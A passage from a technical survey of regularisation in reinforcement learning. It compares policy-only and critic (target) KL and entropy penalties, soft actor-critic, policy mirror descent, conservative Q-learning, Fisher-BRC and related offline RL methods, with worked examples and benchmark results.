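T v(s) = β ln [ sum over actions of μ(a|s) × exp( q(s, a)/β ) ]

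π(a|s) is proportional to μ(a|s) × exp( q(s, a)/β )

The first line is the soft Bellman operator. As the coefficient β grows, the result moves from the ordinary maximum towards the reference policy's average. At state B of the example, the result is 2.54 for β = 0.1, 0.175 for β = 1 and 0.035 for β = 10.

Other penalties give other softened maxima. With the Tsallis entropy, which replaces logarithms with squares, the best policy can give some actions a probability of exactly zero, whereas a KL penalty keeps the probability above zero for every action the reference policy might take.

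### Why repeated updates settle on one answer

The update is useful only if repeating it leads somewhere. Geist and colleagues prove that it does, in a few lines. Take two guesses, v₁ and v₂, and a state s, and label them so that T v₁(s) is the larger of the two results. Let π₁ be the best policy for v₁. It may not be the best policy for v₂, so using it there can only give too low a result. Therefore

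T v₁(s) − T v₂(s) ≤ [ average of q₁ under π₁ − Ω(π₁) ] − [ average of q₂ under π₁ − Ω(π₁) ]

Both brackets contain the same policy, so the penalties and rewards cancel. This leaves γ times the average difference between v₁ and v₂ at the next state, which is at most γ times their largest difference at any state. With γ = 0.99, each round of updates shrinks the largest difference by at least 1%. Therefore, only one set of values stays the same after an update, and Geist and colleagues show that the policy derived from it is the unique best policy for the penalised return.

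This proof breaks down for a policy-only penalty. The actor still chooses π₁ by maximising value minus penalty, but the critic then backs up the value alone, which π₁ does not maximise, so the inequality no longer follows. The stay-or-exit problem from the previous section, where the policy-only critic had three solutions, shows the consequence. If the estimate Q for staying rises slightly, the next estimate rises by

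0.99 × [ σ(Q) + Q σ(Q)(1 − σ(Q)) ]

times as much. Near the middle solution, 2.65, this factor is about 1.09, so errors grow by 9% with every update. The second term in the brackets is responsible. It appears because a higher Q shifts the policy towards staying, which raises the value again. With a target penalty that term disappears. The policy already maximises the very quantity that the critic backs up, so a small shift in the policy has no first-order effect on it. The factor is then 0.99 × σ(Q), which is below 0.99 everywhere.

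### KL control and whole trajectories

For a KL penalty there is a second argument, which rests on entire courses of action instead of single steps. Suppose that transitions are deterministic and γ = 1, and write z(s) for exp( V(s)/β ). Taking exponentials of the soft Bellman equation gives

z(s) = sum over actions of μ(a|s) × exp( r(s, a)/β ) × z(s′)

This equation is linear in z, so finding the best policy becomes a linear algebra problem. The approach is called KL control, and Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2007) is named for this kind of linearity.

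Unrolling the equation to the end of the episode shows that z at the start is the average of exp(total reward/β) over the trajectories of the reference policy. The two-step example has three trajectories. Going left has reference probability 0.5 and reward 0.3, going right and taking the common action has probability 0.495 and reward 0, and going right and taking the rare action has probability 0.005 and reward 3. With β = 1, the average is 1.270, and its logarithm, 0.2393, is the target-penalty agent's penalised score. Under the best policy, each trajectory's probability is its reference probability times the exponential of its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The probability of going left is therefore 0.675/1.270 = 0.531, as before.

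When the penalty is carried into future values, the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how we divide it into decisions. Suppose the agent at A chose once among the three complete plans. There would be no later penalties to count, so it would go left with probability 0.531 under either placement of the penalty. Splitting the choice into two steps leaves that probability unchanged for the target-penalty agent but lowers it to 0.449 for the policy-only agent, even though the available plans, their rewards and their reference probabilities are the same. This is awkward if the penalty is meant to measure how unusual the agent's behaviour is. Zhang describes the same gap in text generation. Updating each token by its plain advantage (its action value minus the value of the state) does not in general produce the policy we would get by treating the whole response as one choice, whereas using soft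 values does.

KL control can also be read as statistical inference, with the reference policy supplying the prior over trajectories and exp(reward/β) acting as the evidence. Liu (2026) explains in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that this reading needs care when transitions are random, because exact inference reweights the transitions as well as the agent's choices. For example, if an action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 0.1. With β = 1, however, exact inference values it at ln(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(10)) ≈ 5.4, as if the agent could make the lucky outcome more likely. The regularised MDP takes the ordinary average over random outcomes and applies the soft formula only to the agent's choices.

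### Soft actor-critic's objective

Soft actor-critic is the best-known method of this family. Its objective is the expected sum over time of

r(s_t, a_t) + β H( π(·|s_t) )

where H is entropy. In the terms of Geist and colleagues, Ω is minus β times the entropy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, derive the method from a procedure that alternates two steps. The first evaluates the current policy with the entropy included, so that V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) − β ln π(a|s). The second moves the policy, at each state, to the member of a chosen family that is closest in KL divergence to the distribution proportional to exp( Q/β ). The family might be all Gaussian distributions, for example, since a robot's actor needs a distribution that is easy to sample from. They prove that, with finitely many actions, alternating the two steps converges to the best policy in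 the family. The practical algorithm replaces each complete step with small gradient updates to neural networks, and the proof doesn't extend that far.

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) shows that the same proof works for a KL penalty towards a reference policy, with the added condition that the divergence stays bounded. This condition matters in practice because the penalty for taking an action once can exceed all the task's rewards if the reference almost never takes that action.

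Haarnoja and colleagues also list practical advantages: the agent explores more widely, and it gives equal probability to actions that seem equally good. The actor's own entropy term has both effects at the current state, so neither requires entropy in the critic. The critic's term adds a preference for reaching states with many good options, which can help exploration but also causes the reward inflation that Yu and colleagues found.

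### How much reward does the penalty cost?

The obvious objection is that a penalised critic is biased. It no longer forecasts reward, and the policy that is best for its objective is generally not the one that earns the most. Geist and colleagues bound the loss. If Ω always lies between L and U, then at every state the penalised optimum earns at least

(best possible return) − (U − L)/(1 − γ)

For a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, L is 0 and U is β ln |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With β = 0.01, eighteen actions and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2.9, in a problem where rewards between 0 and 1 could add up to 100. A non-uniform reference weakens the bound because U becomes β ln(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest probability that the reference gives any action. If μ_min is one in a million, U is 13.8β.

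A variation on the argument gives a more informative bound. The penalised optimum maximises reward minus penalties, so by that measure it does at least as well as the policy that earns the most reward. The reward it gives up is therefore at most β times the reward-maximising policy's discounted divergence from the reference. If the reference is close to that policy, the loss of reward is small, whatever the number of actions.

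In many problems the actual loss is far below either bound. Consider a single choice between two actions whose values differ by 1, with a uniform reference policy. The penalised policy loses 0.27 on average at β = 1 but only 0.00005 at β = 0.1, where the first bound is 0.069. The loss also drops sharply as β falls in the stay-or-exit problem. The target-penalty agent collects only 0.31 out of a possible 20 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the reward for staying permanently exceeds the penalties, and the agent collects almost the full 20.

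Why not make β tiny, then, and be rid of the bias? The price is more data, and Liu works out how much. He assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. Let K be the number of state-action pairs and H = 1/(1 − γ). To come within ε of the best penalised return, a learner needs roughly

K H³ / ( ε × max(ε, β) )

samples, up to logarithmic factors, and for small enough ε no algorithm can do better. The corresponding figure without a penalty is K H³/ε². With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the penalised problem therefore needs about a hundredth of the data.

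The saving arises because small errors in the critic change a soft policy only slightly. Suppose two actions are equally good, but the critic overrates one by 0.1 and underrates the other by 0.1. At β = 1 the resulting policy splits 55/45 instead of 50/50, which lowers the penalised return by only 0.005. Halving the errors would cut this loss to a quarter. By contrast, with errors of the same size, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can choose one that is 0.2 worse.

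However, Liu measures success by the penalised return. Someone who wants to get within ε of the ordinary optimum has to set β to about ε/(H ln |A|), and at that setting the requirement returns to K H³/ε². The faster learning is therefore an advantage for those who think departures are bad in themselves, but those who care only about reward can't keep it without accepting a bias.

### When the reference is the previous policy

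There is another way to avoid a lasting bias, which is to let the reference move. In policy mirror descent, the agent pays for leaving its own previous policy. Policy number k + 1 maximises

average of q_k under π − β KL( π ‖ π_k )

and the solution is proportional to π_k(a|s) × exp( q_k(s, a)/β ). The method takes its name from mirror descent, an optimisation technique that takes steps of limited size, as measured by a divergence suited to the problem.

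This divergence vanishes once the policy stops changing, so the final values contain no penalty under either placement. Geist and colleagues analyse both a version that subtracts the divergence in the critic and one that evaluates the new policy by reward alone. The second is justified if we update the reference before evaluating the policy, because the critic then measures the policy's divergence from itself, which is zero. TRPO and MPO, two widely used algorithms, are closely related to this second version.

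When the critic makes no errors, both versions have the same guarantee. Starting from a uniform policy, the average shortfall from the best possible return over K iterations is at most

[ 2γ × (largest error in the initial values) + β ln |A| ] / [ (1 − γ)² K ]

With γ = 0.99 and initial values that are wrong by up to 100, the bound guarantees an average shortfall of at most 1 only after about two million iterations, so it is not useful as a forecast. It does show that the plain critic is sound when the reference moves.

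### Averaging out the errors

Real critics do make errors, and here the KL penalty has a benefit of its own. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, found it by substituting the mirror-descent update into itself. Each policy is the previous one multiplied by an exponential, so if the first policy is uniform,

π_{k+1}(a|s) is proportional to exp( [ q_0(s, a) + q_1(s, a) + … + q_k(s, a) ] / β )

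The policy depends on the sum of all past estimates, or equivalently on their average multiplied by a weight that increases at every iteration. The agent does not store old estimates, because the previous policy already contains them.

Suppose one action is worth 1.0 and another 0.9, and each new estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. An agent that uses only the latest estimate of each action prefers the wrong one about 36% of the time. If it instead averages a hundred estimates of each action, it prefers the wrong one about 0.02% of the time.

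In a full decision problem, today's estimates feed into tomorrow's targets, so the cancellation needs a proof. Vieillard and colleagues give one for a critic that includes the penalty. Let ε_j be the critic's errors at iteration j. After k iterations the policy's shortfall is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (largest entry of the average of ε_1, …, ε_k) + 4/(1 − γ) × v_max/k

where v_max = (r_max + β ln |A|)/(1 − γ) and r_max is the largest reward. For ordinary value iteration, which has no penalty, the known bound is

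2γ/(1 − γ)² × (weighted average of the largest entries of ε_1, …, ε_k) + 2/(1 − γ) × γᵏ v_max

with the greatest weight on the latest errors and β = 0 in v_max. The penalised version has 1/(1 − γ) where the ordinary one has its square. It also averages the errors before measuring their size, so positive and negative ones can cancel.

Suppose γ = 0.99, the maximum reward is 1, and every error is +0.1 or −0.1. The error term of the ordinary bound is then 1,980, which is useless because no return can exceed 100. If the errors are independent, the average of a million of them is typically around 0.0001. The error term of the penalised bound is then about 0.02, and that bound's other term is about 0.04.

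But if every error is +0.1, the average is still 0.1 after a million iterations and the error term is 20. Averaging removes noise but not a steady bias. In offline learning, a critic tends to overrate the same unfamiliar actions repeatedly, so this result is of little help there.

The penalty also slows learning, since the start-up term falls as 1/k instead of γᵏ. Vieillard and colleagues saw both effects in small random MDPs, drawing one transition per state and action at each iteration. Ordinary value iteration never converged. The penalised version did, and a larger coefficient made convergence slower but steadier.

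Adding an entropy bonus with coefficient τ turns the plain average into a moving average that keeps a share β/(β + τ) of the past at each iteration. Averaging then reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² returns to the error bound, and the method converges to the best entropy-regularised policy instead of the one that earns the most reward. With entropy alone, β is zero and the error bound is no better than the ordinary one. The averaging argument therefore doesn't support soft actor-critic, which uses entropy alone, as Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge.

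An agent that penalises only the policy for moving away from the previous policy also acts on an average of the critic's estimates, because the formula for π_{k+1} holds however the critic obtains them. But the new error bound covers only the penalised critic. In the analysis of the unpenalised critic by Geist and colleagues, the sizes of the errors add up, so errors cannot cancel.

| Reference | Critic | What the theory establishes | Examples |
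|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Penalised | One solution, the best policy for the penalised return | Soft Q-learning, soft actor-critic |
| Fixed | Plain | There may be several solutions | Softmax DQN, SACLite |
| Previous policy | Penalised | Average shortfall goes to zero; independent errors cancel | Dynamic policy programming |
| Previous policy | Plain | Average shortfall goes to zero; no proof that errors cancel | TRPO, MPO |

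The two guarantees that the shortfall goes to zero assume a critic without errors, and the cancellation result assumes that the actor carries out its update exactly, which a neural network can't do. Vieillard and colleagues therefore added an actor and the two penalties to DQN, keeping its other settings at the values that worked best for DQN. They trained on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, with ten seeds, and on the Atari game Asterix with three. Including the penalty in the critic widened the range of coefficients that worked, especially when the entropy coefficient was large. It made much less difference with the KL penalty alone. They conclude that including the penalty in the critic never did harm, which is a weaker claim than saying it raised the best score.

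### Half a million runs of policy mirror descent

In *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent*, Kleuker, Plaat and Moerland (2025) varied two penalties together on a much larger scale. An entropy bonus entered both the actor's objective and the critic's target, while a KL penalty for leaving the previous policy entered only the actor's objective. They tried all 841 pairs of 29 entropy coefficients, from 0 to 1, and 29 KL coefficients, from 0 to 50,000. Each pair had five training runs of a million steps on each of four small tasks: CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), Catch and DeepSea (an exploration puzzle). With further variants, the total came to 504,600 runs.

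The settings that worked formed an L on a chart of the two coefficients. When the KL coefficient was low, the result depended almost entirely on the entropy coefficient, and vice versa. Either penalty can therefore substitute for the other to some extent, but the agents failed to solve the tasks without at least one of them.

Few settings scored well. Kleuker and colleagues computed the share of pairs of settings that reached a score threshold, averaged over thresholds between 90% and 100% of the maximum. The share was 7.5% for entropy with KL. When they kept the entropy bonus but replaced KL with a divergence built from the largest action probability, the share rose to 14.0%. When they replaced KL with squared distance, it fell to 0.8%. The choice of divergence can therefore affect how much tuning a method needs, even when several choices reach similar best scores.

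Lowering the KL coefficient to zero during training gave clearly worse results than keeping it constant, while schedules for the entropy coefficient hardly mattered. Kleuker and colleagues also rescaled CartPole's rewards to vary the maximum return from 5 to 1,000. The smallest coefficients that worked grew in proportion to the maximum return, as we would expect, because the coefficient converts divergence into reward.

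In one variant, Kleuker and colleagues replaced the entropy-regularised action values in the policy update with plain ones and kept the actor's two penalties. The chart showed no noticeable change in performance, which counts against any strong claim that good performance requires a penalised critic. But all four tasks were small, and the aim in each was plain reward, so the agent got no credit for avoiding states where it would have to depart from a reference policy. The case for the target penalty is strongest when the goal is to avoid such states.

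## The case for penalising the value estimates themselves

A target penalty makes the agent avoid states where it would have to depart from the reference policy, but it doesn't correct the critic's predictions of reward. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 50 for an action that is absent from the data and actually earns nothing. A divergence penalty of 5 won't stop the agent from choosing it. On this third view, the penalty should lower the prediction itself.

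*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (Kostrikov et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a single decision. An action is a number between −1 and 1, and the dataset holds 1,000 actions spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. The reward is |a| − 0.125 in that range and minus infinity outside it, so the best actions lie right at the edges of the data. A critic fitted to the recorded rewards continues the upward slope past those edges. The paper then adds a KL penalty on the policy alone. With a small coefficient, the actions that look best lie far outside the data, while a large coefficient makes the best-looking action one near 0, the worst in the dataset.

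The example somewhat understates what the KL penalty can do, because the fitted reference policy was a Laplace distribution, whose log-probability falls in a straight line on either side of its centre. If the critic also rises in a straight line, the best action is either at the centre or as far out as possible, whatever the coefficient. With a bell-shaped reference, some coefficient would put the best action at 0.25. But that coefficient would depend on how steeply the critic rises, which varies from state to state in a larger problem.

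Real critics show the same upward slope. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) attributes it to the usual kind of neural network, whose output tends to continue in a straight line beyond the training data. The paper tests this on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, most of them from simulated robots. In one dataset from a hopping robot, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62, where 1 is the largest possible, while the actions with the highest estimates averaged 0.95. In a maze dataset, the figures were 0.81 and 0.99.

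Bootstrapping, which means training estimates on other estimates, then enlarges the error. Suppose extrapolation adds 0.1 to the estimate for the policy's action at every state, and the discount factor is 0.99. The target for the previous recorded action includes both that 0.1 and the error e inherited from later states, so e = 0.99 × (e + 0.1). This gives e = 9.9, about a hundred times the original error.

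### Penalties on the size of the value function

Researchers were already adding penalties to the critic's loss for another reason. Farahmand, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2008), in *Regularized Policy Iteration*, minimise

(error in the Bellman equation) + λ J(Q)

where J is a norm that is large when Q varies sharply between neighbouring states. A flexible critic can fit the noise in a limited sample, and the norm keeps it smooth. Farahmand and colleagues prove that the estimates then improve with more data as fast as in ordinary regression. They used a similar penalty for planning in *Regularized fitted Q-iteration* (2008) and returned to the subject in *Regularized Policy Iteration with Nonparametric Function Spaces* (2016).

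A norm penalty is a poor way to correct overestimated action values. The 2008 proofs assume that the policy that collected the data takes every action with some probability, and the problem in offline learning arises where this assumption fails. A norm penalty also shrinks estimates towards zero, even when this raises them. If each step gives a reward of −1 and the true values are around −100, the penalty makes an unseen action look like the best one available.

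### What conservative Q-learning subtracts

CQL's penalty lowers Q for the policy's actions and raises it for recorded ones. If the critic is a table with one entry for each state-action pair, we can calculate exactly how far the estimates move.

At a given state, let y(a) be the Bellman target for action a. The data contain action a with frequency μ(a), so the critic minimises

sum over actions of μ(a) × ½ ( Q(a) − y(a) )²  +  λ × sum over actions of ( π(a) − μ(a) ) Q(a)

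(Because of the ½, λ is half the size of the earlier coefficient β₃.) Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

μ(a) ( Q(a) − y(a) ) + λ ( π(a) − μ(a) ) = 0

Q(a) = y(a) − λ ( π(a)/μ(a) − 1 )

If the policy takes an action ten times as often as the data do, the action's estimate falls by 9λ. If the policy never takes it, the estimate rises by λ. Averaging over the policy's own actions gives

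average of Q under π = average of y under π − λ × sum over actions of ( π(a) − μ(a) )² / μ(a)

The last sum is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which is zero only if they agree. So CQL's critic ends up subtracting a divergence at every state, even though CQL's loss contains no explicit divergence term. The target y includes the next state's estimate, so these penalties accumulate over future steps, as they do under a target penalty.

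Chi-squared penalises rare actions much more heavily than KL does. If the reference policy takes an action 1% of the time and the learned policy always takes it, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If the action never appears in the data, no squared error opposes the penalty, and the action's table entry falls without limit while the policy keeps taking it. Kumar and colleagues therefore assume that every action has some probability in the data, and they suggest clipping estimates that fall outside the possible range.

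### The lower bound and its conditions

Kumar and colleagues use this result to prove that the critic doesn't overrate the policy. If the Bellman targets are exact,

estimated V(s) = true V(s) − λ × (expected discounted sum of chi-squared divergences when π starts from s)

so any positive λ gives an estimate no higher than the true value. With a finite dataset, the targets contain sampling error that could push the estimate up again. The bound then holds with high probability if, at every state s in the data,

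λ > C R_max / [ (1 − γ) × √n(s) × χ²(s) ]

where n(s) is the number of records at s, R_max is the largest reward, χ²(s) is the divergence at s, and C depends on how noisy the rewards and transitions are. The required coefficient falls as records accumulate. It grows without limit as the policy approaches the reference, because the penalty then vanishes and the sampling error doesn't.

The theorem covers the average value estimate over the policy's actions, at states in the dataset, when the penalty uses the same policy that the critic is evaluating. It doesn't cover single actions, since the formula raises the estimates of actions that the policy takes less often than they appear in the data. This result assumes that the values are stored in a table. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear critics and some neural networks, but leave a full analysis of deep networks to future work.

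They also analyse a simpler penalty that only lowers estimates, so that Q(a) = y(a) − λπ(a)/μ(a). A large enough λ keeps every estimate below the true value, but this penalty is far too pessimistic. Even a policy identical to the reference loses λ at every step, which adds up to 20 for λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99.

### State B with a penalised critic

At state B of the two-step example, the reference probabilities are 0.99 for the common action and 0.01 for the rare one, and the Bellman targets are their rewards, 0 and 3. Let λ = 0.2, and let p be the probability that the learned policy gives the rare action. The critic settles at

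Q(rare) = 3 − 0.2 × ( p/0.01 − 1 ) = 3.2 − 20p

Q(common) = 0 − 0.2 × ( (1 − p)/0.99 − 1 ) = −0.002 + 0.202p

The actor has no penalty of its own here. It shifts probability towards the action with the higher estimate, and the critic then lowers that estimate. The actor and critic stop changing when the two estimates are equal, at p = 3.202/20.202 = 0.1585, where both actions have an estimated value of 0.03.

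The reference policy μ has an average reward of 0.03. CQL's penalty averages to zero over the reference policy's actions, so the average of Q under μ stays at 0.03. If the two estimates are equal, both must therefore be 0.03. A one-step method's critic gives B the same value, and Eysenbach and colleagues show that this match is not a coincidence. The learned policy actually earns 0.1585 × 3 = 0.4755, so the estimate of 0.03 is too low by 0.4455. This error is 0.2 times the policy's chi-squared divergence of 2.2275, which matches the theorem.

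This balance depends on the actor changing slowly. If it switched entirely to the rare action, the critic would lower that action's estimate to −16.8, and the actor would then switch back entirely. Kumar and colleagues set the actor's learning rate below the critic's for a related reason. Their guarantee for the full algorithm requires the policy to change slowly.

Another theorem in the same paper points to a different policy. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest value under the conservative critic is the one that maximises the return in the data minus the chi-squared penalty. At B, this policy maximises

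3p − 0.2 × ( p − 0.01 )² / ( 0.01 × 0.99 ) = 3p − 20.2 ( p − 0.01 )²

The derivative, 3 − 40.4(p − 0.01), is zero at p = 0.084. This policy earns 0.253 and incurs a penalty of 0.111, so its penalised value is 0.141.

Alternating updates therefore move the policy exactly twice as far from the reference (by 0.1485 instead of 0.07425). Two effects count against raising p. The extra probability goes to an action whose estimate the critic has already lowered, and the critic then lowers that estimate further, which also affects the probability already on that action. The penalised return includes both effects, but an actor that treats the current estimates as fixed accounts only for the first.

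Kumar and colleagues' published algorithm alternates between critic and actor updates, so it resembles the 0.1585 case more than the 0.084 case. Its actor also includes an entropy term, which would shift the figure. At B, the actor behaves as if the coefficient were half its stated size, but the value passed back to A includes the full penalty. With the same λ at A, the alternating agent's values are 0.03 for going right and 0.3 for going left, so it goes right 16% of the time. The agent that maximises the penalised return has values of 0.141 for going right and 0.3 for going left, so it goes right 40% of the time.

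### Predicted and actual returns

In most of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues replaced the policy's average in the penalty with ln Σ exp(Q), a softened maximum over all actions, so the penalty falls mainly on the actions with the highest current estimates. To check for overestimation, they compared the value predicted by each method's critic with the return the policy actually earned. The table gives the predicted value minus the actual return for three datasets from the hopping robot. The "medium" data come from a mediocre policy, "medium-expert" adds expert data, and "mixed" contains data from a policy's training.

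| Method | Medium-expert | Mixed | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL with the lowering term only | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR, which constrains the policy | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |
| Lowest of 2 critics | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 critics | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |

Only the two versions of CQL produced value estimates below the true value, although CQL has also overestimated in later tests. BEAR limited the overestimation of its policy's value on two of the datasets, but its critic was still wrong about other actions. On expert data, BEAR's critic assigned a higher value to the best of a set of random actions than to the recorded ones. The gap kept growing, and performance eventually deteriorated. CQL's critic generally assigned higher values to the recorded actions.

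CQL's advantage over BRAC was largest when the data mixed good and bad behaviour. On D4RL's scale, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, CQL scored 110.5 on a mixture of random and expert hopper data, while BRAC scored 5.8 with a policy-only penalty and 11.1 with a target penalty. The scores were close on data from a single mediocre walking policy, where CQL scored 79.2 and the two BRAC versions scored 72.7 and 81.3. The BRAC scores came from an earlier benchmark, and BRAC appears to have been poorly tuned there, since it scored only 3.8 and −1.1 on expert data from a running robot, where plain imitation scored 107.

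### Building the behaviour policy into the critic

Kostrikov and colleagues change the form of the critic itself. Their method, Fisher-BRC, first fits the behaviour policy μ by imitation and then writes

Q(s, a) = O(s, a) + ln μ(a|s)

Training adjusts only the offset O. A probability distribution has to be small far from its data, so ln μ pulls the estimates down there without needing any examples of bad actions. If O depended only on the state, the actor could do no better than copy μ. If O were unrestricted, it could cancel ln μ and bring back the original problem. Fisher-BRC therefore adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

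λ × (average of |∇O|² over the policy's actions)

where ∇O is the slope of O with respect to the action. With continuous actions, the actor improves by moving up the slope of Q. A flat offset leaves ln μ in charge of the direction, while a steeper one lets the estimated reward pull the policy away from the data.

The method takes its name from the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the slopes of two log-probabilities. The gradient penalty is the Fisher divergence between μ and the policy proportional to exp(Q), if we average it over that policy's actions. Taking slopes removes the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so the method avoids CQL's compute-intensive calculation over all actions. Training took 7.6 hours, including the imitation stage, compared with 16.3 for CQL.

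Kostrikov and colleagues also show that CQL's softened-maximum penalty equals KL( μ ‖ π_Q ) plus a constant, where π_Q is the policy proportional to exp(Q). This is consistent with the chi-squared result because the KL divergence is the term in the critic's loss, and the chi-squared divergence measures how far that term lowers the estimated value of π_Q.

Across fifteen D4RL datasets, Fisher-BRC averaged 68 and the Fisher-BRC paper's own version of CQL averaged 58. Three datasets account for most of the difference, particularly the medium hopper data, where Fisher-BRC scored 99.4 and CQL scored 30.5.

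The ablation shows that both parts of the design are necessary. Without the gradient penalty (λ = 0), Fisher-BRC collapsed on most tasks, and some runs produced invalid numbers. Raising λ from the usual 0.1 to 1 made results more stable on expert data but worse on medium data, where staying close to the recorded behaviour means copying its faults. When Kostrikov and colleagues kept the gradient penalty but removed ln μ from the critic, the method did no better than ordinary soft actor-critic on the offline data.

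Kostrikov and colleagues also noticed a side effect of the CQL term that raises the values of recorded actions. Adding −λQ(s, a) to the loss for a recorded action has the same gradient as adding λ to its reward. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, this acts as a bonus for staying upright, much like the reward inflation that Yu and colleagues found with entropy. When Q-values are stored in a table, CQL's lowering term cancels the bonus on average over the recorded actions. Kostrikov and colleagues still gave Fisher-BRC the same bonus, 5 per step, for a fair comparison.

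### The lowest of several critics

The learner can also lower its estimates without a model of the behaviour policy, by training several critics from different random starting weights and using the lowest of their estimates. These estimates should be close together for actions that are common in the data and further apart for other actions, so using the lowest penalises actions for which the estimates differ. TD3 and soft actor-critic do this with two critics.

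The penalty grows slowly with the number of critics. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest of 2 estimates is on average 0.56σ below the mean, the lowest of 10 is 1.54σ below, and the lowest of 500 is 3.04σ below. The assumption of independence is also doubtful for unseen actions. If every critic extrapolates the same upward slope, even the lowest estimate is too high, which would explain why 20 critics were not enough in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

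Larger ensembles can do well. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* compares several methods, including SAC-N, which is soft actor-critic with N critics, and EDAC, a variant that encourages the critics to differ. SAC-N and EDAC averaged 76.3 and 76.0 on twelve locomotion datasets, compared with 60.8 for CQL. But both scored 0 on all eight maze datasets, where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, while CQL averaged 40.8. Some datasets also need up to 500 critics, which takes a lot of computation.

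### When the estimates are too low

Lowering the estimates can also make the agent miss good actions. In the two-step example, the alternating CQL agent earns 0.4755 at B but values it at 0.03, so it usually goes left for 0.3. If the rare action's reward of 3 is real, every left turn loses about 0.18. If the 3 comes from one lucky record, going left may be wise. CQL's penalty is the same in both cases because it depends on the ratio of the policies' probabilities, not the amount of evidence. With the same λ, an action recorded 10,000 times in a million receives the same penalty as an action recorded once in a hundred.

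Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that CQL and similar methods are too conservative. Their alternative, mildly conservative regularised Q-learning (MCRQ), keeps TD3+BC's actor loss and changes the critic's target to

y − vγ [ y − Q(s, π(s)) ] − γω ( π(s) − a )²

where y is the ordinary target and a is the recorded action. The middle term pulls the target towards the current estimate for the policy's own action. The last term is a cloning penalty. It lowers the estimates of recorded actions that the policy would not take, and it is zero for the action that the policy would take. Any effect on unseen actions must therefore come indirectly, through the network's generalisation.

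Chen and Chen bound the critic's error by an expression that grows with both v and ω, which they take as evidence that strong penalties do harm. With γ = 0.99, the bound holds only when v is below about 0.005, so it doesn't cover their runs on five of the fifteen datasets, where v was between 0.1 and 0.3. Their ablation supports the claim more directly, because raising ω to 2 or more consistently lowered performance on the two datasets they tested.

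MCRQ scored higher than CQL on thirteen of the fifteen datasets and tied on one. It's hard to tell how large the gains were, because Chen and Chen rescaled the scores so that the worst of twelve methods got 0 on each dataset and the best got 1. MCRQ also came first on the medium dataset from the running robot, but that result is little evidence about the critic. Chen and Chen set both v and ω to zero there, which leaves TD3+BC with α = 25 instead of 2.5, so the improvement came from a weaker penalty on the actor.

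PARS, the method proposed in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, lowers estimates more selectively. Some unseen actions lie between recorded ones, and penalising them can also lower the estimates of their recorded neighbours. The runaway slopes occur beyond the outermost recorded actions. PARS therefore penalises only actions that the robot could never perform, at 100 or 1,000 times the allowed range, and trains the critic towards the lowest possible return for them. This encourages the estimates to slope downwards beyond the recorded actions.

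PARS also multiplies the rewards by a large constant and normalises the network's internal layers. Larger outputs make the network distinguish more finely between actions, so raising the estimate for a recorded action has less effect on the estimates for distant actions. The actor keeps TD3+BC's cloning term.

| Average score | TD3+BC | CQL | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 maze datasets | 20.5 | 40.8 | 81.6 |
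| 8 robotic-hand datasets | 64.7 | 54.0 | 79.9 |
| 12 locomotion datasets | 58.2 | 60.8 | 77.3 |

Some of the gain may come from the use of four or ten critics in PARS and the option to choose from about ten groups of settings. But the ablations support the explanation. The best results came from combining the penalty with layer normalisation and larger rewards. Moving the penalised actions close to the allowed range made performance worse, as we would expect if a penalty there also lowers the estimates of useful actions.

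Another test added the penalty to implicit Q-learning, which already had the reward scaling and layer normalisation. The scores on three maze datasets changed by less than two points. Implicit Q-learning trains its critic only on recorded actions and never uses the estimates of unseen actions during training, so correcting those estimates does little to help.

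## The case for using both when rewards and transitions are uncertain

A penalty on value estimates guards against a critic that extrapolates badly, but a critic can also be wrong because its model of the rewards and transitions is wrong. A hospital's records may suggest that a drug helps 80% of patients when it helps 70%, and the real floor may be more slippery than the one in the simulator where a robot was trained. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) argues that a penalty on the policy covers errors in the rewards, while covering errors in the transitions requires an additional term that also depends on the value function. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument from planning to learning.

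### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust MDP starts from a best guess at the rewards and transition probabilities, called the nominal model. Its uncertainty set contains every model within a stated distance of the nominal one. A policy's robust value is the lowest return it would earn under any model in the set, as if an opponent saw the policy and then picked the worst model for it. The best robust policy maximises this value.

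This problem is NP-hard for arbitrary sets, so researchers usually assume that the opponent chooses the errors at each state independently. The set is s-rectangular if the actions at a state share one error budget, and (s,a)-rectangular if each action has its own. Randomising can help the agent when the budget is shared, because the opponent can't fully spoil several actions at once, but it doesn't help when the budgets are separate.

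Even with these assumptions, the usual methods solve a minimisation problem at every state in every Bellman update. Derman and colleagues replace this minimisation with a penalty with an explicit formula.

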